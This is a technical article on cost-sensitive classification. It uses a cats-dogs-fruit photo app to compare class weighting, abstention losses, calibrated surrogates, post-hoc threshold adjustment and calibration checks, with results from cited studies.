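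After weighting, the outputs are no longer the probabilities of the classes. Weighting the cats tenfold multiplies the odds of "cat" by ten, so the blurred animal, which has a 20% chance of being a cat, gets an output of 0.71. A developer who weights the cats and also applies the threshold of 1/11 counts the costs twice, and the app behaves as if calling a cat a dog had a cost of 100. A developer who adds abstention and keeps the usual thresholds of 0.03 and 0.7 will label the blurred animal "cat", although abstaining has a lower expected cost. The correct thresholds for the weighted outputs are about 0.24 and 0.96. The developer can also recover the original probabilities by dividing the odds by ten.

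Some learning algorithms don't accept weights, so developers resample the data instead. Throwing away nine tenths of the dogs wastes data, and duplicating cats can lead a classifier to memorise the duplicates. Ling and Sheng describe a compromise that keeps each example with a probability proportional to the cost of misclassifying it, repeats this to make several training sets, and combines the resulting classifiers. They also describe MetaCost, a 1999 method that estimates probabilities, changes each training label to the one with the lowest expected cost, and trains a new classifier on the changed labels.

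In theory, all these methods only move the threshold when there are two classes. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, observed this in practice in one domain, where resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. Weighting can still change what a classifier learns, sometimes for the worse.

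### Where one weight per class fails

A class weight applies to every photograph of a cat, whatever the wrong answer is. It can increase the penalty for mistakes on cats, but it can't penalize the answer "dog" more than the answer "apple".

Suppose a photograph shows something round and reddish, with an 88% chance of being an apple and a 12% chance of being a curled-up cat. Under the app's cost matrix, answering "apple" has an expected cost of 0.12 and answering "cat" 0.88. The tenfold weight on cats prevents dangerous confusion with dogs, but here it raises the score for "cat" to 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, while "apple" scores 0.88. The app therefore answers "cat", even though "apple" has the lower expected cost.

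No other set of weights fits the matrix either. Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, give a condition for rescaling several classes at once. Every pair of classes i and j must satisfy

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{C(j,i)}{C(i,j)}$$

where w_i is the weight of class i. With K classes, this gives K(K − 1)/2 equations for K weights, and they have a usable solution only if the rank of their coefficient matrix is below K. In the photo app, the cat–dog equation makes the weight of cats ten times that of dogs. The cat–apple and apple–dog equations make all three weights equal. Zhou and Liu call such a cost matrix inconsistent.

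Class weights can still fail when the matrix is consistent, because the condition compares only the two directions of each confusion. Suppose calling a dog a cat also cost 10. Every ratio would be 1, so equal weights would satisfy the condition. But if a photograph is 40% likely to show a cat, 35% a dog and 25% an apple, equal weights lead to "cat", which has an expected cost of 3.75, while "apple" has an expected cost of only 0.75. Class weights are guaranteed to give the label with the lowest expected cost only if all wrong answers for a given true class cost the same.

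Before Zhou and Liu, a common practice was to add up the costs of all possible mistakes on a class and use the total as its weight. For the photo app, the totals are 12 for cats and 3 for each other class, so a cat would count four times as much as a dog. That ratio is too low for confusion between cats and dogs and too high for confusion between cats and apples.

Zhou and Liu's method uses weights from the equations when they have a solution. Otherwise it trains a separate classifier for each pair of classes, with weights for that pair, and lets the classifiers vote. They tested it with decision trees on 20 datasets, using random costs between 1 and 10. Compared with trees that ignored costs, their method lowered the total cost by about 13% on average for consistent matrices and 10% for inconsistent ones. The older weights lowered it by about 7% and less than 5%, respectively. Voting among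 several trees often reduces errors by itself, so part of the 10% reduction may come from voting alone. Zhou and Liu didn't compare their method with computing expected costs from the probabilities of an unweighted classifier.

### A cost for each pair

A loss can instead contain a separate term for each wrong answer. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, point out that cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the true class. If a photograph shows a cat and the classifier gives "cat" 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to "dog" or to "apple". Their loss adds a penalty for probability on particular wrong classes. For a photograph whose true class is j, it is

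$$-w_j \log p_j \; - \sum_{k \ne j} w_{jk} \log(1 - p_k)$$

where w_jk is the extra cost of answering k. In the photo app, every weight w_j would be 1, the extra cost of "dog" on a cat would be 9, and all other extra costs would be 0. Suppose the classifier gives a cat 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "apple". The loss is 0.51 + 9 × 0.36 = 3.7. If "dog" and "apple" swap places, it falls to 1.5. On the round reddish photograph, where class weights led to "cat", minimising this loss correctly leads to "apple".

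With two classes, Ho and Wookey's loss is the same as ordinary class weighting. They tested the two-class version on handwritten digits, treating one digit as a rare disease. A missed case cost $2,000 and a false alarm $100. Weighting reduced the average cost per image from $5.78 to $2.81, with fewer missed cases and ten times as many false alarms. Moving the unweighted network's threshold instead reduced the cost to $4.11, but they chose that threshold to maximise F1, which doesn't account for dollar costs. Elkan's formula gives a threshold of 100/2,100, or about 0.05, and they don't report the unweighted network's results at that threshold.

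In the test with ten classes, one particular confusion cost 20 and all others cost 1. Ho and Wookey trained a network for each of the 90 possible confusions and, as before, compared the results with a network that ignored costs both in training and when choosing a label. On average, the costly mistake fell from 6.7 to 2.6 cases in a test set of 17,500 images, the overall error rate rose from 3.56% to 3.62%, and the average cost fell by 9%. The loss can therefore make one confusion rarer with little increase in overall error, but the test doesn't show whether the costs needed to be in the training.

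### Losses built on a taxonomy

A cost matrix for 1,000 classes has almost a million entries for errors, too many to fill in by hand, but a taxonomy can supply them. Bertinetto and colleagues measure the severity of an error by the height in a category tree at which the branches of the predicted and true classes meet. They also built two loss functions from such a tree.

Their hierarchical cross-entropy splits each probability into steps down the tree. For a cat, the steps are "animal" and then "cat, given that it is an animal":

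$$-\lambda_1 \log p(\text{animal}) - \lambda_2 \log p(\text{cat} \mid \text{animal})$$

If both weights are 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Bertinetto and colleagues multiply the weights by e^(−α) at each level down the tree, so that mistakes near the top count for more. With α = 0.5, each level counts 0.61 times as much as the one above it. After twelve levels the factor is only 0.0025, so training does little to separate closely related classes.

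The second loss changes the training labels. A photograph of a cat normally has a target of 100% "cat". Soft labels move some of that to other classes, with more going to closely related classes than to distant ones. At one of the tested settings, the target for a cat in the photo app would be 91% "cat", 7.5% "dog" and 0.6% for each fruit.

They compared these losses with plain cross-entropy on a 608-class subset of ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of 1,010 kinds of organism. The table gives the results for hierarchical cross-entropy:

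| Dataset | Loss | Error rate | Severity per mistake | Severity averaged over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | Plain | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| | α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| | α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| iNaturalist | Plain | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| | α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| | α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |

The networks with α = 0.5 made milder mistakes, but so many more that the total severity rose. If severity were the real cost, plain cross-entropy would be the best of the three on the ImageNet subset. On iNaturalist, the mild setting reduced the total by about 4% without losing accuracy. The stronger settings help when a person reads a shortlist. On the ImageNet subset, the average severity of the 20 most likely classes fell from 7.05 to 6.14.

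Like other measures based on a category tree, both losses ignore the direction of a confusion and treat calling a cat a dog as a mild mistake. A developer could draw a different tree, with cats far from dogs, but the network might not learn it well. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the iNaturalist tree and trained on that, the mistakes were much more severe, even as measured on the shuffled tree. The researchers suggest that networks respond similarly to classes that look alike, whatever the loss. Redrawing the tree may therefore not help when the most harmful confusion is between two animals that look alike.

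### When does minimising a surrogate give the right decisions?

A loss that contains the right costs can still lead to the wrong decisions. For a photograph that is 76% likely to show a dog, 12% a cat and 12% an apple, answering "dog" has an expected cost of 12% × 10 + 12% × 1 = 1.32, compared with 0.88 for either "cat" or "apple". With the photo app's costs, Ho and Wookey's loss is lowest on such photographs when the outputs are about 37% for "dog" and 32% for each of the others. The app would therefore answer "dog", even though that answer has the highest expected cost, and more training data wouldn't help.

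A surrogate loss is *calibrated* if minimising it, with enough data and a flexible enough model, gives the decision with the lowest expected cost for every input. This differs from the calibration of probabilities, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibrated surrogate may produce scores that aren't probabilities, as long as they lead to that decision.

Training never reaches the minimum in practice, so researchers look for a second guarantee. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) describes it as a bound linking the excess surrogate loss to the excess risk. If training gets close to the lowest possible surrogate loss, the cost of the decisions must also be close to its lowest possible value.

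### A loss with abstention built in

Bartlett and Wegkamp designed a calibrated surrogate for two classes with abstention in *Classification with a Reject Option Using a Hinge Loss* (2008). For apples and oranges, the classifier gives each photograph a score, where +1 stands for "apple", −1 for "orange" and 0 for abstaining. If z is the score for an apple, or minus the score for an orange, their double hinge loss is

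$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - \frac{1-r}{r}\,z & \text{if } z < 0 \\ 1 - z & \text{if } 0 \le z < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

Multiplied by r, the loss is 1 at z = −1, r at z = 0 and 0 at z = 1. These values are the costs of a wrong answer, an abstention and a correct answer, and the loss joins them with straight lines.

This also explains why the loss is calibrated. For photographs with a given probability of an apple, the average loss is again made of straight lines, so it is lowest at one of the corners, −1, 0 or +1. At each corner, the average loss equals the expected cost of the corresponding action divided by r, so the best score is the one for the action with the lowest expected cost. With r = 0.3, the best score is +1 when the probability of an apple is above 0.7, −1 when it is below 0.3, and 0 in between.

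Unlike cross-entropy, the double hinge doesn't reward a classifier for distinguishing a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.95, since the best score is +1 for both. Training focuses on whether a probability lies above or below the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. But these thresholds are fixed during training, so a new abstention cost requires a new classifier. In practice, scores also fall between the loss's corners, and the designer has to choose cut-offs for them.

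The same construction works for cats and dogs if it joins their own costs:

| Truth | Score −1: "dog" | Score 0: abstain | Score +1: "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **dog** | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

For the blurred animal, the average loss at the three corners is 2, 0.3 and 0.8. The lowest is at a score of 0, so the app abstains. The app switches between actions at probabilities of 0.03 and 0.7, as it should. But the construction requires the actions to lie along a line with abstention in the middle, and four labels don't fit that arrangement.

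### Abstention as an extra class

For more than two classes, a developer can add "abstain" to the list of labels and train on the longer list. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with a calibrated loss of this kind, which they designed for handing cases to an expert. If every error costs 1 and abstaining costs r, each training photograph has weight 1 as an example of its true class and weight 1 − r as an example of "abstain". The average loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights, and choosing the label with the largest output then gives Chow's rule. With r = 0.3, the classifier answers "apple" if the posterior for apple is 0.8, which is above the 0.7 weight for "abstain", and abstains if the posterior is 0.6.

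The method extends to any cost matrix. For each photograph, every action gets a weight equal to the largest cost for the photograph's true class minus the cost of that action. A photograph of a cat gives a weight of 10 to "cat", 9.7 to "abstain", 9 to each fruit and 0 to "dog". For the blurred animal, the outputs are 28% for "abstain", 22% for "cat", 20% for each fruit and 9% for "dog", so the app correctly abstains.

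Such a loss is calibrated for the whole cost matrix, but a small error in the outputs can reverse the decision. Even for a perfectly clear cat, the best outputs are 26.5% for "cat" and 25.7% for "abstain", because one very large cost in the matrix shrinks the differences between the outputs for all the other actions.

*Bayes-Consistent Losses* calls abstention and deferral the most intensively studied of these problems, and recent work looks for guarantees beyond calibration. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that earlier score-based losses lack realizable consistency. A loss has this property if minimising it finds a perfect model whenever the chosen family of models contains one. The paper proposes losses that have this property and are also calibrated.

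### A yes-or-no classifier for each class

In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) reduce abstention to the weighting of two classes. The method uses the fact that Chow's rule depends only on whether each class's probability is above 1 − r.

Their system has one yes-or-no classifier per class, and all of them can share a single neural network. The apple classifier should accept a photograph if the probability of an apple is above 1 − r. By Elkan's formula, a two-class learner has this threshold when wrongly accepting costs 1 − r and wrongly turning away costs r. For a photograph of true class y, the loss adds up these weights over all K classifiers:

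$$r\,\phi(g_y) + (1-r)\sum_{k \ne y} \phi(-g_k)$$

Here g_k is the score of classifier k, which accepts if the score is positive, and φ is any two-class surrogate. If exactly one classifier accepts the photograph, the system gives that classifier's label. It abstains if none accepts or if more than one does. Two perfect classifiers would never accept the same photograph when r is below 1/2, because two classes can't both have a probability above 1/2. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the combined loss is calibrated for abstention exactly when φ is calibrated for ordinary two-class problems. This allows a wide choice of φ, including losses that can't be used to estimate probabilities.

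The method as published assumes that every error costs 1. If no error costs less than abstaining, the method can use a full cost matrix by replacing 1 − r with C(i, j) − r as the weight for classifier i wrongly accepting an example of class j. In the photo app, the dog classifier would then have a weight of 0.3 for turning away a dog, 0.7 for accepting a fruit and 9.7 for accepting a cat. It would correctly accept a photograph with a 90% chance of showing a dog and a 10% chance of showing an apple, since 0.3 × 0.9 is more than 0.7 × 0.1. If the 10% chance were of a cat instead, it would correctly turn the photograph away.

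Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the published version on ten datasets with seven abstention costs from 0.1 to 0.4, using either the hinge loss or the S-shaped sigmoid loss as φ. They compared it with other methods, including cross-entropy with a confidence threshold and the extra-class loss. The table shows results for three image datasets with r = 0.1, first with correct training labels and then with a quarter of them changed at random. The figures are costs per 100 test images, so a system that always abstained would score 10.

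| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Extra class | Yes-or-no, hinge | Yes-or-no, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Clothing | 7.82 | 3.79 | 3.82 | 5.47 |
| Japanese characters | 4.31 | 3.53 | 2.43 | 2.39 |
| Digits, noisy labels | 1.30 | 7.88 | 7.85 | 0.51 |
| Clothing, noisy labels | 9.78 | 8.44 | 9.44 | 5.33 |
| Japanese characters, noisy labels | 7.88 | 8.35 | 8.69 | 2.84 |

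With correct labels, cross-entropy did badly on clothing and Japanese characters because its network was overconfident and almost never abstained. The researchers tried to correct this by softening its probabilities, but a better correction might have closed much of the gap. When abstaining cost 0.4, and so mattered less, cross-entropy had the lowest cost on all three datasets. The evidence for the yes-or-no method is more consistent on the five two-class datasets, where the classifiers were simple linear models. With correct labels, the hinge version had a lower average cost than cross-entropy in 34 of 35 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny.

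Models trained with the extra-class loss generally abstained more than those trained with the other losses. The loss's narrow margins may be one reason, since at r = 0.1 even a label that is certain to be correct beats abstention by only 1 to 0.9.

Calibration doesn't explain the sigmoid version's success with noisy labels. If a quarter of the training labels are wrong, no label can be more than about 75% likely given the photograph. At r = 0.1 the system needs a label to be 90% likely before it answers, so a perfect minimiser of the loss would always abstain. The hinge version always abstained on three of the two-class datasets. The sigmoid version failed to minimise its own loss and abstained on only 11% to 63% of the same test cases, and it did better because the test labels were correct.

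### Limits on each kind of error

Some designers would rather limit how often each error may happen than state what it costs. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) train two-class systems this way in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*. The photo app's designer might require it to call at most 1% of cats "dog" and at most 10% of dogs "cat", and to abstain as rarely as possible within those limits.

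The app learns one region of photographs that could be cats and another of photographs that could be dogs, and it abstains where the two overlap. The cat region must contain at least 99% of cats, and the dog region at least 90% of dogs. Kalan and colleagues replace the error rates and the size of the overlap with surrogates so that the method works with neural networks. They report better results than an earlier method that first estimates the probabilities.

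A stricter limit for cats has much the same effect as a higher cost for calling a cat a dog, so this method can express unequal costs for the two directions of error. It cannot yet express unequal costs for different pairs of classes, because it covers only two classes. The guarantee also allows each class's error rate to exceed its limit by a margin that shrinks as that class gets more training examples. With 100 cats and 10,000 dogs, the margin for cats would be several times the margin for dogs. The guarantee is therefore weaker for the rare class, even when errors on that class are the more costly ones.

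## Does training on the real costs give better decisions?

Developers who weight a loss function by people's real costs usually expect those costs to shape what the system learns and to improve its results as measured by the same costs. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call this expectation the "aligned learning premise". They tested it against the two-step alternative of training with ordinary cross-entropy and applying the costs afterwards.

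### Pneumonia, cats and maple trees

The first test used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of fourteen conditions or with none. Autor and colleagues assumed that X-rays showing pneumonia matter 99 times as much as the others. They trained one network with that weight in the loss. They trained another without weights, then multiplied its probability for pneumonia by 99 and rescaled all its probabilities to sum to 1. They compared the two networks by their weighted loss on held-out X-rays.

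The second network had a lower average loss than the first (0.749 against 0.805), even though the first was trained to minimise the quantity that the test measured. The second network was ahead after each of the 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and in all five runs.

They repeated the test with three other lung and heart conditions. They also tried a different kind of network, a transformer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. For these, they gave the weight of 99 to the class that was hardest to recognise, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. In the table, "label score" is the total weight of the images that the network labelled correctly. A higher label score is better, as is a lower loss. The figures are averages over five runs.

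| Class with weight 99 | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Label score, weighted training | Label score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
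| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower loss in all six cases. In every case except infiltration, even the worst run without weights had a lower loss than the best run with them.

The differences in decisions are much smaller. For cats, the loss fell by 27%, but the label score rose by only 0.001, or about one more cat labelled correctly out of a thousand. A loss can improve a lot without changing any label, because it also falls when probabilities far from the threshold get better. The largest gain in label score was 6%, for pneumonia. But only about 0.3% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test set contained roughly 55 cases, and Autor and colleagues note that the score depends heavily on single X-rays. The five runs measure how much the result varies with the randomness of training, but not how much it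 depends on those 55 cases.

A developer still has to take the costs into account. The unweighted pneumonia network did clearly worse than the weighted one when Autor and colleagues left its outputs unadjusted. Many published gains from weighting, such as Ho and Wookey's with ten digits, come from comparisons with a network that didn't use the costs at all. These comparisons show that using the costs helps, but they don't show that it is better to use them in training than to adjust the outputs afterwards.

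Two applications are enough to refute the claim that training on the real costs is always best, but not to establish how often it is worse. Autor and colleagues used one network design for each application and kept the standard training settings, which may not be the best for a weighted loss. They gave each class a single weight, so they didn't test a loss that penalises "dog" more than "apple" when the photograph shows a cat. They also didn't let the networks abstain.

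### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a loss function, which they call choosing and learning. For choosing, the loss function determines which output is best given what the network has learned. For learning, it determines how much the network gains from more information. They argue that weights have the right effect on choosing but can weaken learning.

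Suppose that a fraction q of some similar-looking X-rays show pneumonia, and that those have weight w in the loss. If the network outputs p for all of them, its average loss is

$$-wq\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to p is zero. This gives wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and therefore

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With w = 99, the best output is about 0.92 for an X-ray with a true probability of 0.1, and 0.99 for one with 0.5. These outputs are so similar that the network gains little from learning to tell the two kinds of X-ray apart. If half the X-rays are of each kind, separating them lowers ordinary cross-entropy by 0.10. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same ratio of 99 to 1 but average 1, the reduction in loss is only 0.008. Autor and colleagues argue that larger weights with the same ratio wouldn't help, because engineers would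 have to make the training steps smaller to compensate.

Good evidence supports the part about choosing. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, an earlier study of pneumonia, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) trained networks with several different weights and compared the networks' outputs with how often the X-rays showed the disease. The outputs closely followed the formula.

The claim about learning is harder to accept as it stands. If a system must answer and the costs are 99 and 1, its threshold is 1%. Telling 10% from 50% then changes no decision, but telling 0.5% from 2% does. If both kinds of X-ray are again equally common, cross-entropy rewards the first distinction about 42 times as much as the second, while the weighted loss rewards it about 3 times as much. Weighting therefore shifts learning towards distinctions near the threshold, as its supporters say it should. Autor and colleagues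 acknowledge that weights increase the gain from learning at extreme probabilities, and that weighting might be best where the early stages of learning are very easy.

So it is still unclear why the weighted networks did worse even by the weighted loss. Perhaps learning to tell 10% from 50% also helps a network near the threshold. Another possible reason is noise. In the pneumonia test, about 190 training X-rays carried nearly a quarter of the total weight, so the oddities of a few patients could have strongly influenced the network.

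A related explanation from statistics is that unweighted estimates are more precise when all the data are equally noisy. Autor and colleagues object that the unweighted network should then have done better without any adjustment, and it didn't. This objection isn't convincing, because even perfect probabilities would have a high weighted loss before adjustment.

Noise would also fit the earlier study, in which the effect was tiny. The task had only two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia, and the researchers averaged the outputs of several networks, which removes much of the randomness. They measured each set of outputs by each of three weighted losses, after converting the outputs to suit that loss. Networks trained with a ratio of 99 to 1 had a loss of 0.01370 when measured at that ratio, while networks trained with a ratio of about 2 to 1 had a loss of 0.01365 on the same measure. The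 researchers could reject the hypothesis that training on a loss gives the best results on that loss (p = 0.0014), but a difference of 0.4% hardly matters in practice. Autor and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in their study because they used more classes.

### One model for many costs

The case for training without weights is stronger when a system may abstain, because the system then has two thresholds that can be far apart. Suppose that missing pneumonia costs 99, a false alarm costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.3. The system should abstain when the probability of pneumonia is between 0.3% and 70%, so it should abstain at 60% but diagnose pneumonia at 80%. A network trained with a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases would ideally output 99.3% for the first and 99.7% for the second, so a small error in the output could lead to the wrong decision.

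A network trained to estimate probabilities also works with any cost matrix and any abstention cost without retraining, as long as its probabilities are accurate. If the cost of abstaining in the photo app falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the thresholds for telling cats from dogs move from 3% to 1% and from 70% to 90%.

Converting a class-weighted network's outputs back into probabilities restores some of this flexibility. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested a conversion method on pneumonia detection. The conversion corrects the scale of the outputs, but it can't add distinctions that the network didn't learn.

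When a model is trained on a full cost matrix, converting its outputs back into probabilities may be impossible. Suppose a developer builds the photo app for choosing flea treatments and gives apples and oranges the same costs for every answer. The best outputs then depend only on the combined probability of the two fruits, so nobody can later recover which fruit was more likely. Autor and colleagues prove that recovery is possible when the payoff matrix used in training is invertible, but this matrix is not invertible because apples and oranges have identical payoffs.

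### When the weights stop mattering

Earlier research had found a different problem, that the effect of weighting can fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. At first, the networks called more photographs "dog" when dogs had more weight. After 1,000 epochs, the share of photographs they called "dog" was no longer clearly related to the weights.

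The likely reason is that these networks were large enough to label every training photograph correctly. A smaller model has to get some photographs wrong, and the weights influence which ones. For simple linear networks, theorists had already proved that long training puts the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position then depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton also gave 5% of the training photographs the wrong label, so that no sensible rule could fit them all. The weights still had little effect, because the networks memorised the wrong labels too.

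The weights kept part of their effect under L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, but not under dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because a developer would have to tune an unrelated setting for a cost to affect the system's decisions.

Weights can still matter in practice, because developers often stop training early. Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of weights fade in BERT, a language model they trained to recognise paraphrases, but this took more than 100 epochs. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four. Fading can't explain the pneumonia result, because those networks reached their lowest loss within ten epochs and the weighted ones did worse from the start.

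Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, and the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. Weighting the rarer animal didn't correct imbalances of up to 16 to 1 in the training data, though weighting did help simpler models on artificial data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a theory of how the effect fades. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises the theory as showing that weights don't alter the final model but can speed up training when classes are imbalanced.

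That speed may be valuable for rare classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without loss weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 of training, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions eventually learn the same thing, so the weights help only if training stops early. The experiment tracked the network's labels, so some of the speedup may come from a change in how the network chooses labels rather than from faster learning. Adjusting the outputs of the unweighted network could produce that part of the speedup without weighted training.

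### When a model is too limited

Weighting has a clearer advantage when a model can't get all the probabilities right. Suppose the photo app must answer, and its photos show three equally common kinds of blurred animal, with a 1%, 15% and 50% chance of being a cat. Its model is so small that it can divide them into only two groups. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model puts the first two kinds together and outputs 8% for them. This is below the threshold of 1/11, so the app calls both "dog", and its average cost over the three kinds is 0.70. If cats have ten times the weight of dogs, the loss is lowest when the model puts the last two kinds together. The app then calls both "cat", and its average cost is 0.48, the same as with perfect probabilities.

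In 2003, Vinciotti and Hand developed this idea for credit scoring, where defaulters are usually far rarer than good borrowers. They reported that a "local" method of building scorecards outperformed standard methods on real banking data. *Benchmarking local classification methods* describes their view that a local method relies mainly on training examples near the boundary between classes, because an accurate fit matters most there.

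Operations researchers have mathematically compared the two-step approach with an integrated one, which involves choosing the model whose decisions would have cost least on the data. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that with enough data, the two-step approach is better if some version of the model matches the truth exactly, and the integrated approach is better if none does.

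No real model matches the truth exactly, but the two-step approach can still be better when the model is nearly right, as Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, examined the cases in between, where the model's flaws and the noise in the data cause errors of similar size. There the integrated approach has less systematic error but the two-step approach is less sensitive to noise, so either can have the lower cost.

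These theorems apply to classification only by analogy. They concern decisions that vary smoothly, such as how much stock to order, and the integrated approach they analyse minimises the cost of those decisions directly instead of weighting a loss. Still, they suggest that training on the costs is most promising for a small model with plenty of data, such as a simple credit scorecard, and least promising for a large network with few examples of the costly class.

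In abstention tests by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, putting the costs into training often gave better results, although overconfident probabilities explain at least part of the difference. In the broadest comparison, *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (2022), Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues tested both approaches on nine real datasets from different fields. They found that the way a system turns its outputs into decisions generally affected the total cost more than the loss function used in training.

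## What if the system's probabilities are wrong?

Applying the costs after training works only if the probabilities are accurate enough, and they need to be more accurate when the costs are unequal. Given its costs, the photo app should answer "dog" only when the probability of a cat is below 0.03. Suppose it gives each photograph in a similar set a 0.02 probability of showing a cat, but 8% of them show cats. The app answers "dog" at an average cost of 0.8, when abstaining would cost 0.3. Suppose it makes the same six-point error on fruit, giving "orange" a probability of 0.20 when the true rate is 26%. Answering "apple" then costs 0.26 on average, which is still less than the 0.3 cost of abstaining, so the error doesn't change the decision.

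*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this loss when a system must choose between two labels. A wrong probability causes a loss only if it changes the decision. The loss is then the distance between the true rate and the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two error costs (when correct answers have no cost). The choice between "dog" and abstaining works the same way, with a multiplier of 10, so the app loses 10 × (0.08 − 0.03) = 0.5 per photograph. A high error cost therefore lowers the threshold, so that a smaller error in the probability is enough to cross it, and also raises the loss for each point by which the true rate exceeds it.

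The direction of the error also matters. The app loses at most 0.3 if it overestimates the probability of a cat and abstains on an obvious dog, but it can lose up to 9.7 if it underestimates that probability and answers "dog".

Low thresholds are also hard to check. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the animals labelled "dog" are cats requires a sample of 99 with no cats, because 0.97⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the sample contains one cat, it has to include at least 157 animals. For the 30% threshold on fruit, nine photographs without an error are enough. If calling a cat a dog cost 1,000, the threshold would be 0.03%, and the check would take about 10,000 photographs without an error. A system that meets the threshold can still fail the check. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 99 contains no cats only about 14% of the time.

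### What calibration can hide

The simplest check that probabilities are calibrated, or match observed frequencies, looks only at the app's confidence in its chosen label. Of all the photographs that it labels with 98% confidence, 98% should have the right label. Suppose there are 1,000 of them:

| Label given | Photographs | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" or "orange" | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
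| "dog" | 200 | 16, all cats | 8% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The app passes this check perfectly, although its "dog" labels are far too risky. A check for each class would reveal the problem by counting how many of the photographs with an output of 2% for "cat" show cats.

Developers often correct a classifier's probabilities on held-out data, because modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. A popular method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities. It can't reduce the app's confidence when it predicts a dog without also reducing its confidence when it predicts a fruit. A separate correction for "cat" or a lower threshold would help here. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that these remedies are equivalent for two classes, provided that the true rate never falls as the classifier's output rises.

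But even probabilities that are calibrated for each class are correct only on average. Suppose the app labels 1,000 animals "dog", with an output of 2% for "cat", and 20 of them are cats. Of those cats, 16 might be among the 200 animals that are small and fluffy, and only four among the other 800. Labelling all 1,000 animals "dog" costs 200. Abstaining on the fluffy ones would cost 60, plus 40 for the four cats still labelled "dog", for a total of 100. Correcting the outputs can't achieve this, because the fluffy animals and the others have the same output.

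Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of error *grouping loss*. They derive upper and lower bounds on how much it worsens decisions, which a developer can use to judge when recalibration is enough and when the model itself needs more work. One remedy is multicalibration, which calibrates the probabilities within many subgroups as well as overall. In their tests on language tasks, it led to better decisions than ordinary recalibration and used fewer resources than training the model further.

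### Blurred photographs and unfamiliar animals

A probability of 20% can reflect two situations. The photograph may be blurred, and the app may have seen thousands of similarly blurred photographs in training, a fifth of which showed cats. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data wouldn't reduce, because the blur has removed the information. Or the photograph may be sharp but show a hairless cat, when the training data contained no hairless animals. The uncertainty is then epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more examples would reduce it.

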